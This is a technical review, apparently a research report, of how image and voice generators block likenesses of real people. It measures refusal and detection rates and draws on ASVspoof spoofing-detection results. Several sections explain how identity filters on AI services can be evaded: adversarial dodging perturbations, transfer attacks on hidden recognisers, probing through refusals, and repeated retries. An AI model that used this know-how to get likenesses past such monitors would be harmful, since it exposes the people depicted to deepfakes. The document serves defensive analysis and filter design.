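The simplest explanation is that a description of a face carries too little information to identify someone. A few words can specify a superhero's costume, which identifies her even if the face is wrong, but the same build, hair colour and eye colour fit thousands of men. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their celebrity descriptions were rather generic. They used one method for every category to keep the comparison consistent, although it suited costumes better than faces.

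The results from the open-weight models support this explanation, because no filter could have removed likenesses from their output. The table shows the results for celebrities, with indirect requests ordered as short description, longer description and keyword list.

| Model or group | Refused | Recognisable output |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models, average | 0%, 0%, 0% | 6%, 6%, 3% |
| Eleven hosted services, average | 7%, 8%, 5% | 9%, 8%, 8% |
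| Gen-4 Image | 0%, 0%, 2% | 2%, 2%, 4% |
| GPT Image 1 | 5%, 7%, 2% | 10%, 15%, 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 1%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 20%, 11% |
| Nano Banana | 39%, 34%, 4% | 12%, 8%, 16% |
| Titan Image G2 | 18%, 39%, 23% | 4%, 5%, 4% |

The unfiltered models produced slightly fewer recognisable celebrities than the hosted services did. If filters were the main reason for the low rates, the unfiltered models should have produced more. They may be weaker generators, but at least one of them, FLUX.1-dev, can draw famous people from their names. *ReVision* used FLUX and another model to make its test pictures of public figures from named requests, and a detector flagged 82.9% of them as showing a public figure, which would hardly be possible if FLUX had failed at most of its share. In Sony AI's test, FLUX gave recognisable output for only 1–4% of celebrity descriptions. The two tests used different people,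 and *ReVision* chose very famous ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that FLUX could produce some of the faces in Sony AI's test but did not do so from the descriptions.

Gen-4 Image refused nearly all requests for celebrities by name and almost none by description, yet few of the descriptions produced a likeness. For superheroes, it refused 18% of the longer descriptions, and 43% gave recognisable output. Its safeguards were evidently much weaker against descriptions than against names, and celebrities were protected mainly because the generator didn't draw them well from a description. A better generator or a more detailed description could remove that protection, even with the same filter.

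Hoag and colleagues offer other explanations. A developer may have removed celebrities from the training data, trained the model to forget their faces, or set the service to alter a famous face before delivering the picture. Neither measure in the benchmark would detect these safeguards, because the user still gets a picture and it shows nobody famous. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a service has no safeguards.

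Not every likeness that got through was a filter failure. Hoag and colleagues did not check the pictures against each company's rules, and OpenAI's rules probably permitted many of the recognisable celebrities that GPT Image 1 generated.

### Which check refused the request

The benchmark cannot directly measure how much the output filters contributed. The services returned a general content moderation code, which could mean that a name was on a blocklist, that a classifier flagged the prompt, or that another classifier rejected the finished image. Nano Banana, Google's Gemini image model, returned no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals after checking by hand that they occurred on prompts other services had refused. A benchmark could measure the output filters' contribution for Google's models by collecting the separate celebrity codes that Google Cloud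 returns for prompts and finished images.

Nano Banana refused 39% of the short celebrity descriptions but only 4% of the keyword lists. If every refusal came from an output filter correctly blocking a likeness, then without the filter the short descriptions would have produced a likeness 51% of the time (39% refused plus 12% delivered), and the keyword lists 20%. No unfiltered model in the test came near 51%, and it is hard to see why a short description would work so much better than a list of up to 50 keywords. More likely, a check on the prompt reacted to how the description was phrased, or an output check blocked realistic people who resembled nobody in particular.

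Titan's refusals also seem to depend on the text of the prompt. It refused 18% of the short celebrity descriptions and 39% of the longer ones, while the share of recognisable pictures hardly changed. A longer description gives a prompt filter more to detect, but it could also produce a better likeness for an output filter to catch, so this evidence is weaker.

The prompts may have made refusals more common than in ordinary use. The researchers gave the language model each subject's category and background, and some of these hints ended up in the descriptions. A prompt filter could then refuse because the text mentioned a celebrity, without identifying which one. Hoag and colleagues add that some services may use language models in their safeguards, which could make those safeguards better at spotting prompts that a language model wrote.

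If every refused request would have produced a likeness, refusals by the eleven hosted services stopped 6.8 likenesses for every 8.2 that got through, or 45%, averaged over the three kinds of request. This is an upper limit that holds regardless of which check acted. It falls to 23% without Nano Banana and Titan, and is about 2% for Imagen 4. The real shares are probably lower, since many of the refused requests would have led to a stranger's face. The calculation leaves out safeguards that work without refusing and assumes the detector's results are correct.

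So an output filter ought to be the best defence against indirect requests, but these results show little sign that the services' output filters were blocking many pictures of celebrities. It is unclear whether Google's rules for Imagen forbade the pictures that got through. If they did, its filters missed nearly all such pictures. The test predates the image models OpenAI has released since April 2026, and nobody has published comparable figures for those.

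### How well vision-language models recognise celebrities

Sony AI's results depend on an automated detector, and it makes many mistakes. The researchers compared 14 openly available vision-language models on 14,809 labelled pictures and chose Qwen3-VL-30B, which had the best accuracy, 67.7%, and the best F1 score, 71.3%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+\text{errors}}$$

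where *TP* is the number of pictures correctly flagged. An accuracy of 67.7% means about 4,780 errors, which puts *TP* at about 5,940. The set contained 6,885 pictures of the intended subjects, so the detector's recall was about 86%. Its precision was only about 61%, and it flagged roughly 48% of the pictures that people had labelled as not showing the intended subject.

That last figure overstates the problem for celebrities. The labels recorded whether a picture showed one particular subject, while the detector checked for any known person, character or logo. A web search for one cartoon character can easily return another, which the detector would be right to flag. Many of the other pictures were failed attempts to draw a named subject, which are hard cases. The detector flagged fewer than one in ten of the pictures from the celebrity descriptions, so its false alarm rate there must be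 far below 48%.

Some of the 8% may not be likenesses of the people the prompts described. A picture of a described actor counts as recognisable even if the detector identifies him as a different actor or detects a sports logo on his shirt. The researchers looked informally at some examples, but nobody checked the rest of the benchmark's pictures by hand.

Older models also tended to flag too much. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on pictures of well-known characters and of others that only resembled them. According to Hoag and colleagues, the models' recall was generally above 80% but their precision was below 60%. An operator that used such a model as an output filter would block many original characters that look a bit like famous ones.

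With real people, missed likenesses may be the bigger problem. The *ReVision* researchers had three vision-language models look for forbidden content in 800 generated pictures:

| Model | Copyrighted characters flagged | Public figures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.4% | 60.4% |

The models found nearly all the characters but missed between 17% and 40% of the public figures. A model only had to flag that a public figure was present, not identify which one. The labels came from the prompts, so some of the misses may be pictures where the generator failed to draw the person. The test did not count false alarms, so a model that flagged every face would have scored 100%.

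GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost the same for different reasons. The Qwen model always answered but often failed to recognise less prominent people. GPT-4o declined to answer on 41 pictures, 40 of which showed public figures, and the researchers counted these as misses. It scored 78.2% on the pictures it did answer. These percentages imply that about 187 pictures showed public figures, of which GPT-4o flagged 115, declined 40 and missed 32. An operator that also blocked the pictures GPT-4o declined to answer on would have caught 155 of the 187, or 82.9%, the same as with Gemini.

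If Sony AI's detector was as poor at spotting public figures as its smaller predecessor, the benchmark missed some of the celebrities. The share of flagged pictures can be corrected for this. Let *q* be the share flagged, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The true share of likenesses is then

$$g=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For celebrity descriptions, *q* is about 8.5%, excluding refused prompts. If the detector's recall is 60%, *g* would be about 14% with no false alarms and about 6% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Even 14% is only about half the uncorrected rate for cartoon characters, so poor recognition by the detector can explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A dedicated face recogniser, checked against people who know the celebrities well, would give a much better estimate.

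## Small changes that mislead face and speaker recognition

An output filter's face recogniser can fail on a picture of someone any viewer would recognise. One cause is an adversarial perturbation, a deliberate change to the picture that people may barely notice. In published tests, some researchers report that recognition failed every time, but they had advantages that a user of a hosted generator lacks.

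### Being taken for someone else and not being recognised

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, distinguish impersonation, where an attacker wants the recogniser to mistake one person for a particular other person, from dodging, where the attacker only wants the recogniser not to identify the person correctly. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) call dodging "obfuscation" in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*.

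Let *x* be a picture of person *p* and δ a change small enough that people still see *p*. With the similarity score *s* and threshold *t* from earlier sections, dodging requires

$$s(x+\delta,\,p)<t$$

and impersonating another person *q* requires

$$s(x+\delta,\,q)\ge t$$

Someone trying to get a singer's likeness past a blocked list needs dodging, which means altering the face so that the filter no longer matches it to the singer. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone needs impersonation, which means making one face match a specific other person's. Impersonation could backfire against a filter, because the filter would still block the picture if the altered face matched somebody else on the list.

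If a filter uses an approved list, such as GPT-4o's preset voices, an output passes only if it matches the approved voice. Evading the filter would therefore require impersonating that voice, rather than avoiding a match as with a blocklist. The same is true of a consent check that compares two recordings.

Much of the research on speaker verification concerns impersonation, since banks and phones use this software to keep impostors out. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes how the evaluation set of ASVspoof 5, a spoofing-detection competition, includes adversarial attacks for the same reason. Research on adversarial make-up has also focused on impersonation, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). A high success rate at impersonation is weak evidence about how well a filter would detect people on a blocked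 list.

### Failure rates in the laboratory

Sharif and colleagues first altered photographs in software to fool neural networks whose inner workings they knew. When they could change the whole face, dodging and impersonation both succeeded every time against a network trained on 2,622 celebrities. When they changed only a pair of spectacle frames drawn on the face, about 6.5% of the picture, dodging still always succeeded, and impersonation succeeded in 92% of attempts against the celebrity network.

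Three of the researchers then wore printed versions of the frames. They avoided recognition in 80–100% of their photographs, though one of them needed larger frames against one network. Impersonation worked in 16–100% of photographs, depending on who was imitating whom. In two of the six pairings, the success rate fell to zero when the network had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone.

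Later physical tests also had mixed results. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), impersonation succeeded about half as often in front of a camera as in software. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) reports that the recognisers still correctly identified the attacker who tried to evade them.

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, tested dodging on a network that identified 251 speakers by voice. Its accuracy fell from 94% to zero under the strongest attack and to 25% under the weakest. They also tested whether a change computed for one network would mislead another. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with recordings of 40 speakers, and *Attention-aggregated Attack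 for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested it with faces.

| Test | Failures before the change | Failures on the network it was made for | Failures on a different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, speaker misidentified | 6% | 100% | 64–92% |
| Chen and colleagues, equal error rate for men's voices | 1.2% | 57% | 18% |
| *Attention-aggregated Attack*, dodging with a standard method | not reported | 99% | 31–44% |

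An attack is usually much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the recogniser, but it can still be effective. Jati and colleagues measured their high transfer rates on two fairly small research networks, which had error rates of only 2% and 13% on unaltered recordings.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common, so 50% is as bad as guessing. Chen and colleagues' 18% probably understates the risk to a filter. At that threshold, 18% of comparisons between different people also count as matches, which no service could tolerate. A stricter threshold would let more than 18% of the altered recordings through.

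### What a user of a hosted service can change

In all these tests, the researchers could edit the picture or recording that the recogniser received, or at least wear something in front of the camera. A user of a hosted generator controls only the request and any upload. The output goes straight from the generator to the filter, and the user sees it only if it passes. Editing it afterwards might mislead a social network's face matching, but the generator's own filter has already run by then.

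Exact control matters because these changes are fragile. In Sharif and colleagues' whole-face test, the average change to a pixel was 1.7, while printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9. Even cropping the face differently can undo the effect. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods of altering pictures on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, keeping the recogniser the same but varying the face detector that crops the picture for it. The methods worked almost every time with the expected detector, but with others the success rate ranged from 22% to 99%. Designing the changes for several detectors improved transfer by up to 27%. How the system resized the picture made little difference.

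Uploading a picture or recording gives a user more control, but the generator makes a new one from it, and the user's alteration has to survive that step too. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Mimic Blocker* by altering voice samples to protect the speakers from cloning. Six listeners compared recordings in 50 sets. They almost always heard the altered sample as the same speaker, but in 91.3% of judgements they were sure that the clone made from it was someone else. That would be a failure for a user trying to evade a filter, who needs the clone to sound like the real person.

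Speaker verification software still matched virtually all the altered samples to the right speaker, even though the cloning model failed on them. The two systems can therefore fail separately, but the study does not show how often an upload check might fail while cloning still works. To find out, an operator would have to test its own check and generator together.

Kilany and Mahfouz also describe Adv-CPG, a portrait generator that masks identities as it generates pictures. This avoids the problem of control only for someone who runs the generator, and a person who can do that with an open-weight model has no hosted filter to evade.

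### What a refusal gives away

Services keep their recognisers private, but users can still see whether they received a picture. In principle, somebody can learn about a hidden recogniser by sending it many slightly different inputs and watching the answers. Kilany and Mahfouz note that one such method for faces needs many queries to work satisfactorily.

A hosted generator makes this kind of search harder. Each request produces a new picture, so users can't resubmit the same output with a slight change. A refusal may also have come from the prompt filter rather than the output filter. Separate error codes for the two filters, such as Google Cloud's, would remove some of that uncertainty. The codes also help honest users and researchers, so an operator has to weigh that benefit against what they reveal.

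The other way to attack a hidden recogniser is to prepare the change on a similar model and hope it also works on the hidden one. This could matter for services that use a general vision-language model to examine uploads. Kilany and Mahfouz report that images made with a method called AnyAttack misled many commercial models of this type. They do not report testing the safety monitors that image services run, which may differ from the models the public can use.

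Users can also simply ask again and rely on chance. If the filter misses a fraction *m* of likenesses and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* likenesses gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

If a filter misses 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 3% after three attempts, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. Suspending an account after three blocks would reduce this chance more than halving the miss rate would, at least for a user who would otherwise make 100 attempts. These figures are rough, because a filter that recognises one picture of a singer will probably recognise a similar one. None of these studies measured how well suspensions work in practice. Among innocent users, they would most affect those whose images the filter repeatedly blocks by mistake, such as a woman who resembles the singer. People can also avoid suspension by opening several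 accounts.

Many of the pictures that users get past the filter by retrying will be poor likenesses. The pictures most likely to pass are those with the lowest similarity scores, and Verma and colleagues found that human raters generally thought generated faces with lower scores looked less like the person.

### Keeping the person recognisable

Evasion succeeds only if people still recognise the person. Most studies start with a genuine photograph or recording and limit how far the pixels or sound may change, so the altered version usually remains recognisable, though it may look or sound worse. Kilany and Mahfouz say two older methods produce low-quality images because they change every pixel of the face. A newer method, AdvFaces, mainly changes certain areas and had a 97% success rate at avoiding recognition. Chen and colleagues' altered speech scored about 3.6 on a quality scale, compared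 with 4.5 for the original.

Generated faces differ from photographs in a way that makes filters easier to evade. Even good generated likenesses scored low in the tests by Verma and colleagues, so ordinary variation between pictures may push a likeness below a filter's threshold without any adversarial perturbation. Results from tests that start with photographs don't capture these ordinary misses, and they may exaggerate what a deliberate attacker can do to a hosted service.

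*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) re-examines work on protecting photographs from face recognition and argues that the picture given to the recogniser and the threshold score for a match can both distort the results. It traces a table of thresholds in later studies to a single earlier paper. A reported success rate may therefore not apply to a service that crops faces differently or uses a stricter threshold.

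### Who moves last

Photo cloaking shows why it matters who acts first. A person alters photographs of herself before posting them, hoping that a company that collects them will learn a wrong version of her face and later fail to recognise her in an ordinary photograph. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a popular tool for this. It reported at least 95% protection, and complete success against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that the commercial tests searched only 50 images and that the alterations were visible.

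*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection, that a cloak has to work against every recogniser anyone builds later. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the photograph's owner can't change the cloak, but the company can still change its recogniser.

The researchers tested both tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, cloaking one person's photographs at a time and averaging the results over 20 people. An ordinary recogniser misidentified cloaked users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for other users. After the researchers trained it on examples of cloaked faces, it did no worse on cloaked users than on anyone else. They made these examples with the public tools and didn't need to know how the tools worked internally.

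Even a company that knew nothing about cloaking could defeat it by waiting for newer recognisers. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser it targeted, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser released a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a recogniser built from OpenAI's CLIP image model. Switching to a newer tool didn't protect people who had already posted photographs cloaked with the old one. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the targeted recogniser's error rate was only 6%.

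Research on hiding a speaker's identity has found much the same. In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), many systems pushed the equal error rate above 50% when attackers did not know about the disguise, but the best systems reached only 16–26% against recognisers built with considerable knowledge of it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) then invited teams to build better recognisers, and the best cut the equal error rate by 25–44% relative to the standard recogniser. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), systems that had scored at least 40% dropped to a band starting at 20%, and their ranking changed. Voice anonymisation also changes how the speaker sounds to people, so these figures measure how much a recogniser can improve, not how often a recognisable voice would escape a filter.

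An output filter reverses the order, because the operator installs it before the user chooses a request or upload. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this kind of evasion favours the attacker, who can adapt to a defence already in place. The operator can improve the recogniser later, but it can't recall a fake that people have already downloaded. At most, it can recheck stored outputs, remove copies from its own app and act against the account.

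The operator can still update the filter before the next request. A trick that worked yesterday may stop working without the user knowing why, as may have happened with NewsGuard's indirect requests for Zelensky on Sora. The operator's advantage therefore depends on finding and fixing misses quickly. If a method gets 200 likenesses a day past the filter, blocking it after two days instead of 30 leaves 400 fakes in circulation instead of 6,000. A later fix does not undo the evader's earlier successes, whereas people who cloak their photographs get no second chance with the ones they have already posted.

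Cloaking could also weaken a filter by accident. If a singer posts only cloaked photographs and an operator uses them as her reference pictures, the filter may miss her likeness. The operator could fix this by asking her for an unaltered photograph when she opts out, because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one such photograph among the cloaked ones was enough to defeat the cloaking tools.

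### Compression, noise and style

Ordinary processing often weakens adversarial perturbations. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) found that image compression and random noise clearly reduced the protection that Fawkes and a similar tool, OPOM, provide. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) also describes early cloaks as having limited robustness to common changes.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on speech. These are their equal error rates for men's voices, using one of the methods they tested. Unaltered recordings had an equal error rate of 1.2% on both recognisers.

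| Treatment of the altered speech | Recogniser it was made for | Different recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 18% |
| Added noise | 13% | 6% |
| Audio compression | 22% | 8% |
| Smoothing | 39% | 13% |
| Removal model trained on examples of the alteration | 31% | 6% |

No treatment restored normal accuracy, and a model trained to remove ordinary background noise had almost no effect. Knowing the source of the alteration helped much more with another method. In that case, a removal model trained on examples brought the error back to about 1%.

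An operator could use this by checking a noisy or compressed copy alongside the original. The copy's poor quality would not matter, since the user would receive the original. But every extra copy adds another chance of a false match. The benefit would come mainly from checking uploads, because users of a hosted service can't edit the output before the check.

Ordinary changes of pose, lighting or style can also stop the recogniser from identifying a person. A user who isn't trying to evade the filter may ask for a watercolour of a senator and get a picture that voters recognise but that scores as a poor match to her photographs. The studies of adversarial perturbations test small changes to realistic faces and voices, so they don't measure how often a filter misses pictures like this. An operator needs to test the filter separately on stylised likenesses, with people who know the faces judging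 whether each one is recognisable.

### Using more than one recogniser

Changes that fool one recogniser don't always fool another, so a second recogniser should catch some of what the first misses. In *Attention-aggregated Attack*, the standard method dodged the recogniser it targeted 99% of the time and three others 31–44% of the time. A filter that combined the targeted recogniser with one of the others, and blocked a face when either matched it, would have stopped at least 56–69% of the altered faces, because the second recogniser alone caught that share. Against a stronger method in the same tests, the minimum falls to 41–54%.

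Adding a second recogniser increases false blocks. If each recogniser has a false match rate of one in a million and the list holds 10,000 people, the chance of a false block could rise from 1% with one recogniser to as much as 2% with both. The operator could tighten both thresholds to compensate, but would then miss more likenesses.

To reduce computation, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran an accurate recogniser first and a more robust one only when the first one's best match had low confidence. This kept accuracy high, and fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures needed both. Everybody in their test was in the collection, so weak matches were unusual. In an output filter, most generated faces would match nobody on the blocked list and would go on to the second recogniser, so most of the saving in computation would disappear.

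Training a recogniser on altered examples also helps, but mainly against the kind of alteration used in training. Jati and colleagues' best version raised accuracy from zero to 43% against their strongest attack, but lowered accuracy on clean speech by two percentage points. Its accuracy against another type of attack was only 9%.

An operator could instead try to detect altered uploads and refuse them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a detector for cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. If half their test pictures were cloaked, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one upload in 10,000 were altered, only about 5% of its warnings would be correct. Many of those correct warnings would also involve people who had cloaked their own photographs for privacy and wanted to use one for something harmless, such as a birthday card.

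## What spoofing-detection competitions measure and what carries over

Companies that clone voices publish few error rates, so much of the public evidence on how software handles cloned speech comes from competitions. One long-running series, ASVspoof, grew out of a 2013 conference session on attacks against automatic speaker verification (ASV) software. In the first competition, in 2015, teams had to distinguish genuine recordings from the output of text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud in a target's voice, and voice-conversion systems, which make one person's recorded speech sound like another person.

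Later editions made the problem harder. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings, and the 2019 edition was the first to include deepfakes from neural networks. The 2021 edition added the effects of phone lines and compression. It provided more than a million recordings, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). The fifth edition, ASVspoof 5, took place in 2024.

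ASVspoof 5 set two tasks. In Track 1, a spoofing detector scores each recording, with a higher score meaning it is more likely to be genuine. In Track 2, the system also receives reference recordings of a claimed speaker. It should accept only genuine recordings of that speaker and reject both other people and clones of the speaker's voice. A bank that identifies customers by voice needs a Track 2 system.

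An identity filter does neither job, because it should flag a clone of a protected person for sounding like that person.

### The recordings in ASVspoof 5

Three papers with the main title *ASVspoof 5* describe the competition. The 2024 paper gives an overview and the first results. Wang, Delgado and colleagues describe the database in the 2025 paper and evaluate the entries of 53 teams in the 2026 paper.

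Earlier ASVspoof editions mostly used about 100 speakers in a sound-treated room. ASVspoof 5 used almost 2,000 volunteers who had read audiobooks aloud at home on their own microphones. The Track 1 evaluation set had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. The fakes came from 16 types of attack, none of which appeared in the training or development recordings. Nine were text-to-speech or voice conversion systems, ranging from recent neural networks to an older method that joins fragments of the target's recorded speech. The other seven were adversarial attacks, which ran a finished fake through a filter designed to mislead a spoofing detector, a speaker recogniser or both.

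The specialists who made the evaluation fakes could test them on substitute detectors and recognisers, then adjust their systems to fool these better. The organisers also removed clues unrelated to synthesis, such as the constant peak volume of some cloning systems and the unusually short opening silences of others. A detector could have scored well by learning those patterns, then failed when someone changed the volume.

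### Two ways to keep score

A spoofing detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings it rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. This rate is easy to compare across systems, but it treats the two mistakes as equally serious, and testers can find the threshold only if they already know which recordings are fake.

ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked Track 1 by a detection cost function:

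$$\text{cost}=\beta\,P_{\text{miss}}+P_{\text{fa}},\qquad \beta=\frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi}$$

Here *P*<sub>miss</sub> is the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejects, and *P*<sub>fa</sub> is the share of fakes that it accepts. A miss in ASVspoof is therefore closer to a false block, which is nearly the opposite of a missed likeness.

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake (π = 0.05) and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. That gives β = 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Each percentage point of rejected genuine speech therefore adds almost twice as much to the cost as a point of accepted fakes, because genuine recordings are assumed to be 19 times as common as fakes. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so any detector with a higher cost is worse than having no detector.

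Each error rate is a share of its own group, so the cost doesn't depend on how many fakes the testers included, unlike the precision OpenAI reported for GPT-4o's voice classifier.

### How well the entries did

In the closed condition, teams could train only on the competition's data and, for Track 2, one extra collection of speech. In the open condition, they could also use large speech models pretrained on outside recordings, provided those recordings did not overlap with the evaluation data. The costs below are the lowest each system could have reached at any threshold.

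| Measure | Best baseline | Best entry, closed | Best entry, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1, equal error rate | 29.1% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Track 1, lowest cost | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| Track 2, lowest cost | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.076 |

The baselines were detectors that had done well on earlier ASVspoof recordings, so their 29% shows how much worse a good detector can perform when the recordings and attacks change. The open entries did much better, mainly because of the pre-trained speech models.

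New cloning technology was not always the hardest to detect. In the closed condition, the older method of joining speech fragments was the hardest to detect, while two recent text-to-speech systems were among the easiest. In the open condition, the older method was among the easiest, and an off-the-shelf cloning model was the hardest. For the better half of the entries, the typical minimum detection cost (a measure of error) on that model was 0.33, more than four times the winner's over all attacks.

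Adversarial attacks made detection much less accurate in the closed condition. In the database paper, Wang and colleagues tested the two Track 1 baselines on one cloning system before and after such an attack. The equal error rate rose from 16% to 50% for the baseline whose design the attack targeted, and from 23% to 58% for the other, which it had not targeted. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than real speech. The open entries greatly narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks, though adversarial fakes generally remained harder to detect. The effect also varied between systems, and the winner of the closed condition did better on two of the altered fakes than on the originals.

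Neural compression, in which one part of a neural network encodes the sound and another part rebuilds it, was the hardest kind of processing for detectors. In the closed condition, the winner's cost on such recordings was 0.35 and the runner-up's was 0.55. In the open condition, the best three entries stayed below 0.2. The rebuilding step resembles the last stage of speech synthesis, so it can leave similar traces in a genuine recording. As phones and meeting software adopt neural compression, a detector that looks for those traces will reject more genuine speakers.

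After the competition, the organisers invited the five best open teams to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Their equal error rates were 3.3–4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5, but 10–12% on recordings from 2015 and 16–27% on recordings from 2019. The detectors did worse on the older fakes even though those were made with older technology. They had probably learned what fakes sound like among home-made audiobooks, whereas the older collections were studio recordings. Outside ASVspoof 5, the only error rate below 10% was one team's 6.9% on celebrity recordings gathered online.

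Training on more varied data helped only somewhat. The organisers trained one detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested each version on 14 collections. The best combination still had an equal error rate of 12.7% over all 14 collections.

A newer competition, WildSpoof, has produced the same pattern. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one track for building voice-cloning systems and another for verification systems that reject clones, both using speech recorded outside the laboratory. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its spoofing detector had an equal error rate of 0.16% on the kind of data it was trained on, but also that unfamiliar collections, including ASVspoof 5, remained a critical challenge.

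### Thresholds chosen in advance

The lowest cost in the results table assumes a threshold that nobody could have known beforehand. Suppose a detector scores recordings from 0 to 10, and its developers test it on five genuine recordings and five fakes. When they deploy it, people use cheaper microphones and all the scores tend to be lower.

| | Scores of genuine recordings | Scores of fakes |
|---|---|---|
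| In development | 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| In service | 7, 6, 4, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 |

In development, a threshold of 5 separates genuine recordings from fakes perfectly. In service, the same threshold accepts no fakes but rejects three of the five genuine recordings, for a detection cost of 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, which is worse than having no detector. The best threshold in service would have been 3.5, which rejects only one genuine recording and costs 0.38. Most of the original cost therefore came from keeping the development threshold. The detector still ranks most genuine recordings above most fakes, and its equal error rate in service is 20%.

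ASVspoof 5 measured this gap by also calculating each entry's actual detection cost, using a threshold fixed in advance. That threshold is only meaningful if the scores are calibrated, so that a score indicates how much more likely the recording is if it is genuine than if it is fake. The organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. The 2024 *ASVspoof 5* overview reports that the winner of the open condition had a lowest possible cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1. The third-placed entry was slightly worse at ranking recordings, with a lowest possible cost of 0.094, but its actual cost was only 0.138. Of the 34 open entries, 15 had an actual cost of 1 or more.

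The winning entry's scores ran from 0 to 1, but the fixed threshold was about −0.64, so it accepted every recording. In the evaluation paper, Wang and colleagues converted the scores to the right scale with a one-line formula, which removed most of the excess detection cost. The ranking ignored calibration, so the team had little reason to correct the scale. A company that deployed the same detector without checking the scale would have had no protection.

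Thresholds are harder to repair when the recordings change. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, set a detector's threshold on ASVspoof 2019 recordings, where the detector's equal error rate was 0.21%, and applied the same threshold to other recordings. On a sample from ASVspoof 2021, the equal error rate was 7.9%, but the old threshold rejected 34% of genuine speech. On celebrity recordings from the internet, the equal error rate was 11.2%, and the old threshold rejected 78.7% of genuine speech while accepting 0.3% of fakes. The celebrity result has a detection cost of about 1.5 under ASVspoof 5's formula.

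Zhou and Wang also tried seven ways to correct the detector without knowing which recordings were genuine. They proved that corrections that keep the scores in the same order can't lower the equal error rate, because every possible split into accepted and rejected recordings stays the same. These corrections can only improve the position of the threshold. One of them treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then fitted a new threshold between them. It reduced the rejection of genuine celebrity speech from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the ASVspoof 2021 sample, where 96% of recordings were fakes, both quarters consisted mostly of fakes, and the corrected detector accepted everything.

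That failure matters for identity filters, whose traffic is even more imbalanced. If one output in 10,000 sounds like a protected person, the top quarter of similarity scores comes almost entirely from legitimate outputs, and a threshold fitted this way would block a large share of them. To set the threshold properly, an operator needs a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

Detection thresholds need to be set on a new sample when the fakes change. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) tested whether separate thresholds for men and women could make a detector fairer. The separate thresholds almost equalised the false alarm rates, but when most of the training data came from women, detection of fakes fell from 97–99% to 84–92%. When the thresholds were set on one type of attack and tested on another, the false alarm rate rose above 70%.

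Errors are easier to notice in a spoofing detector than in an identity filter. Genuine customers will complain the same day if a bank's detector starts rejecting them, but users have no reason to complain when an identity filter starts missing clones from a new voice model.

### Why a successful clone should be detectable

Since a voice generator's output is always synthetic, the Track 1 results matter to its operator only for checks on uploads and consent recordings.

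Track 2 offers more relevant evidence, because a voice clone that fools a speaker recogniser is one that an output filter could block. If a clone of a senator fools a bank's recogniser, the recogniser must have given it a high similarity score against the senator's real voice. A filter with the same recogniser, the same threshold and a recording of the senator would give the clone the same score and block it. This is an inference from tests of speaker verification, since ASVspoof did not test any output filter.

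The 2024 overview plots how each attack affected a standard speaker recogniser, and the database paper gives the equal error rates for telling the target's real recordings from the clones. At 50%, the recogniser could not separate the two at all, which is the best result for an identity filter. A low rate means the clones scored well below the target's real recordings.

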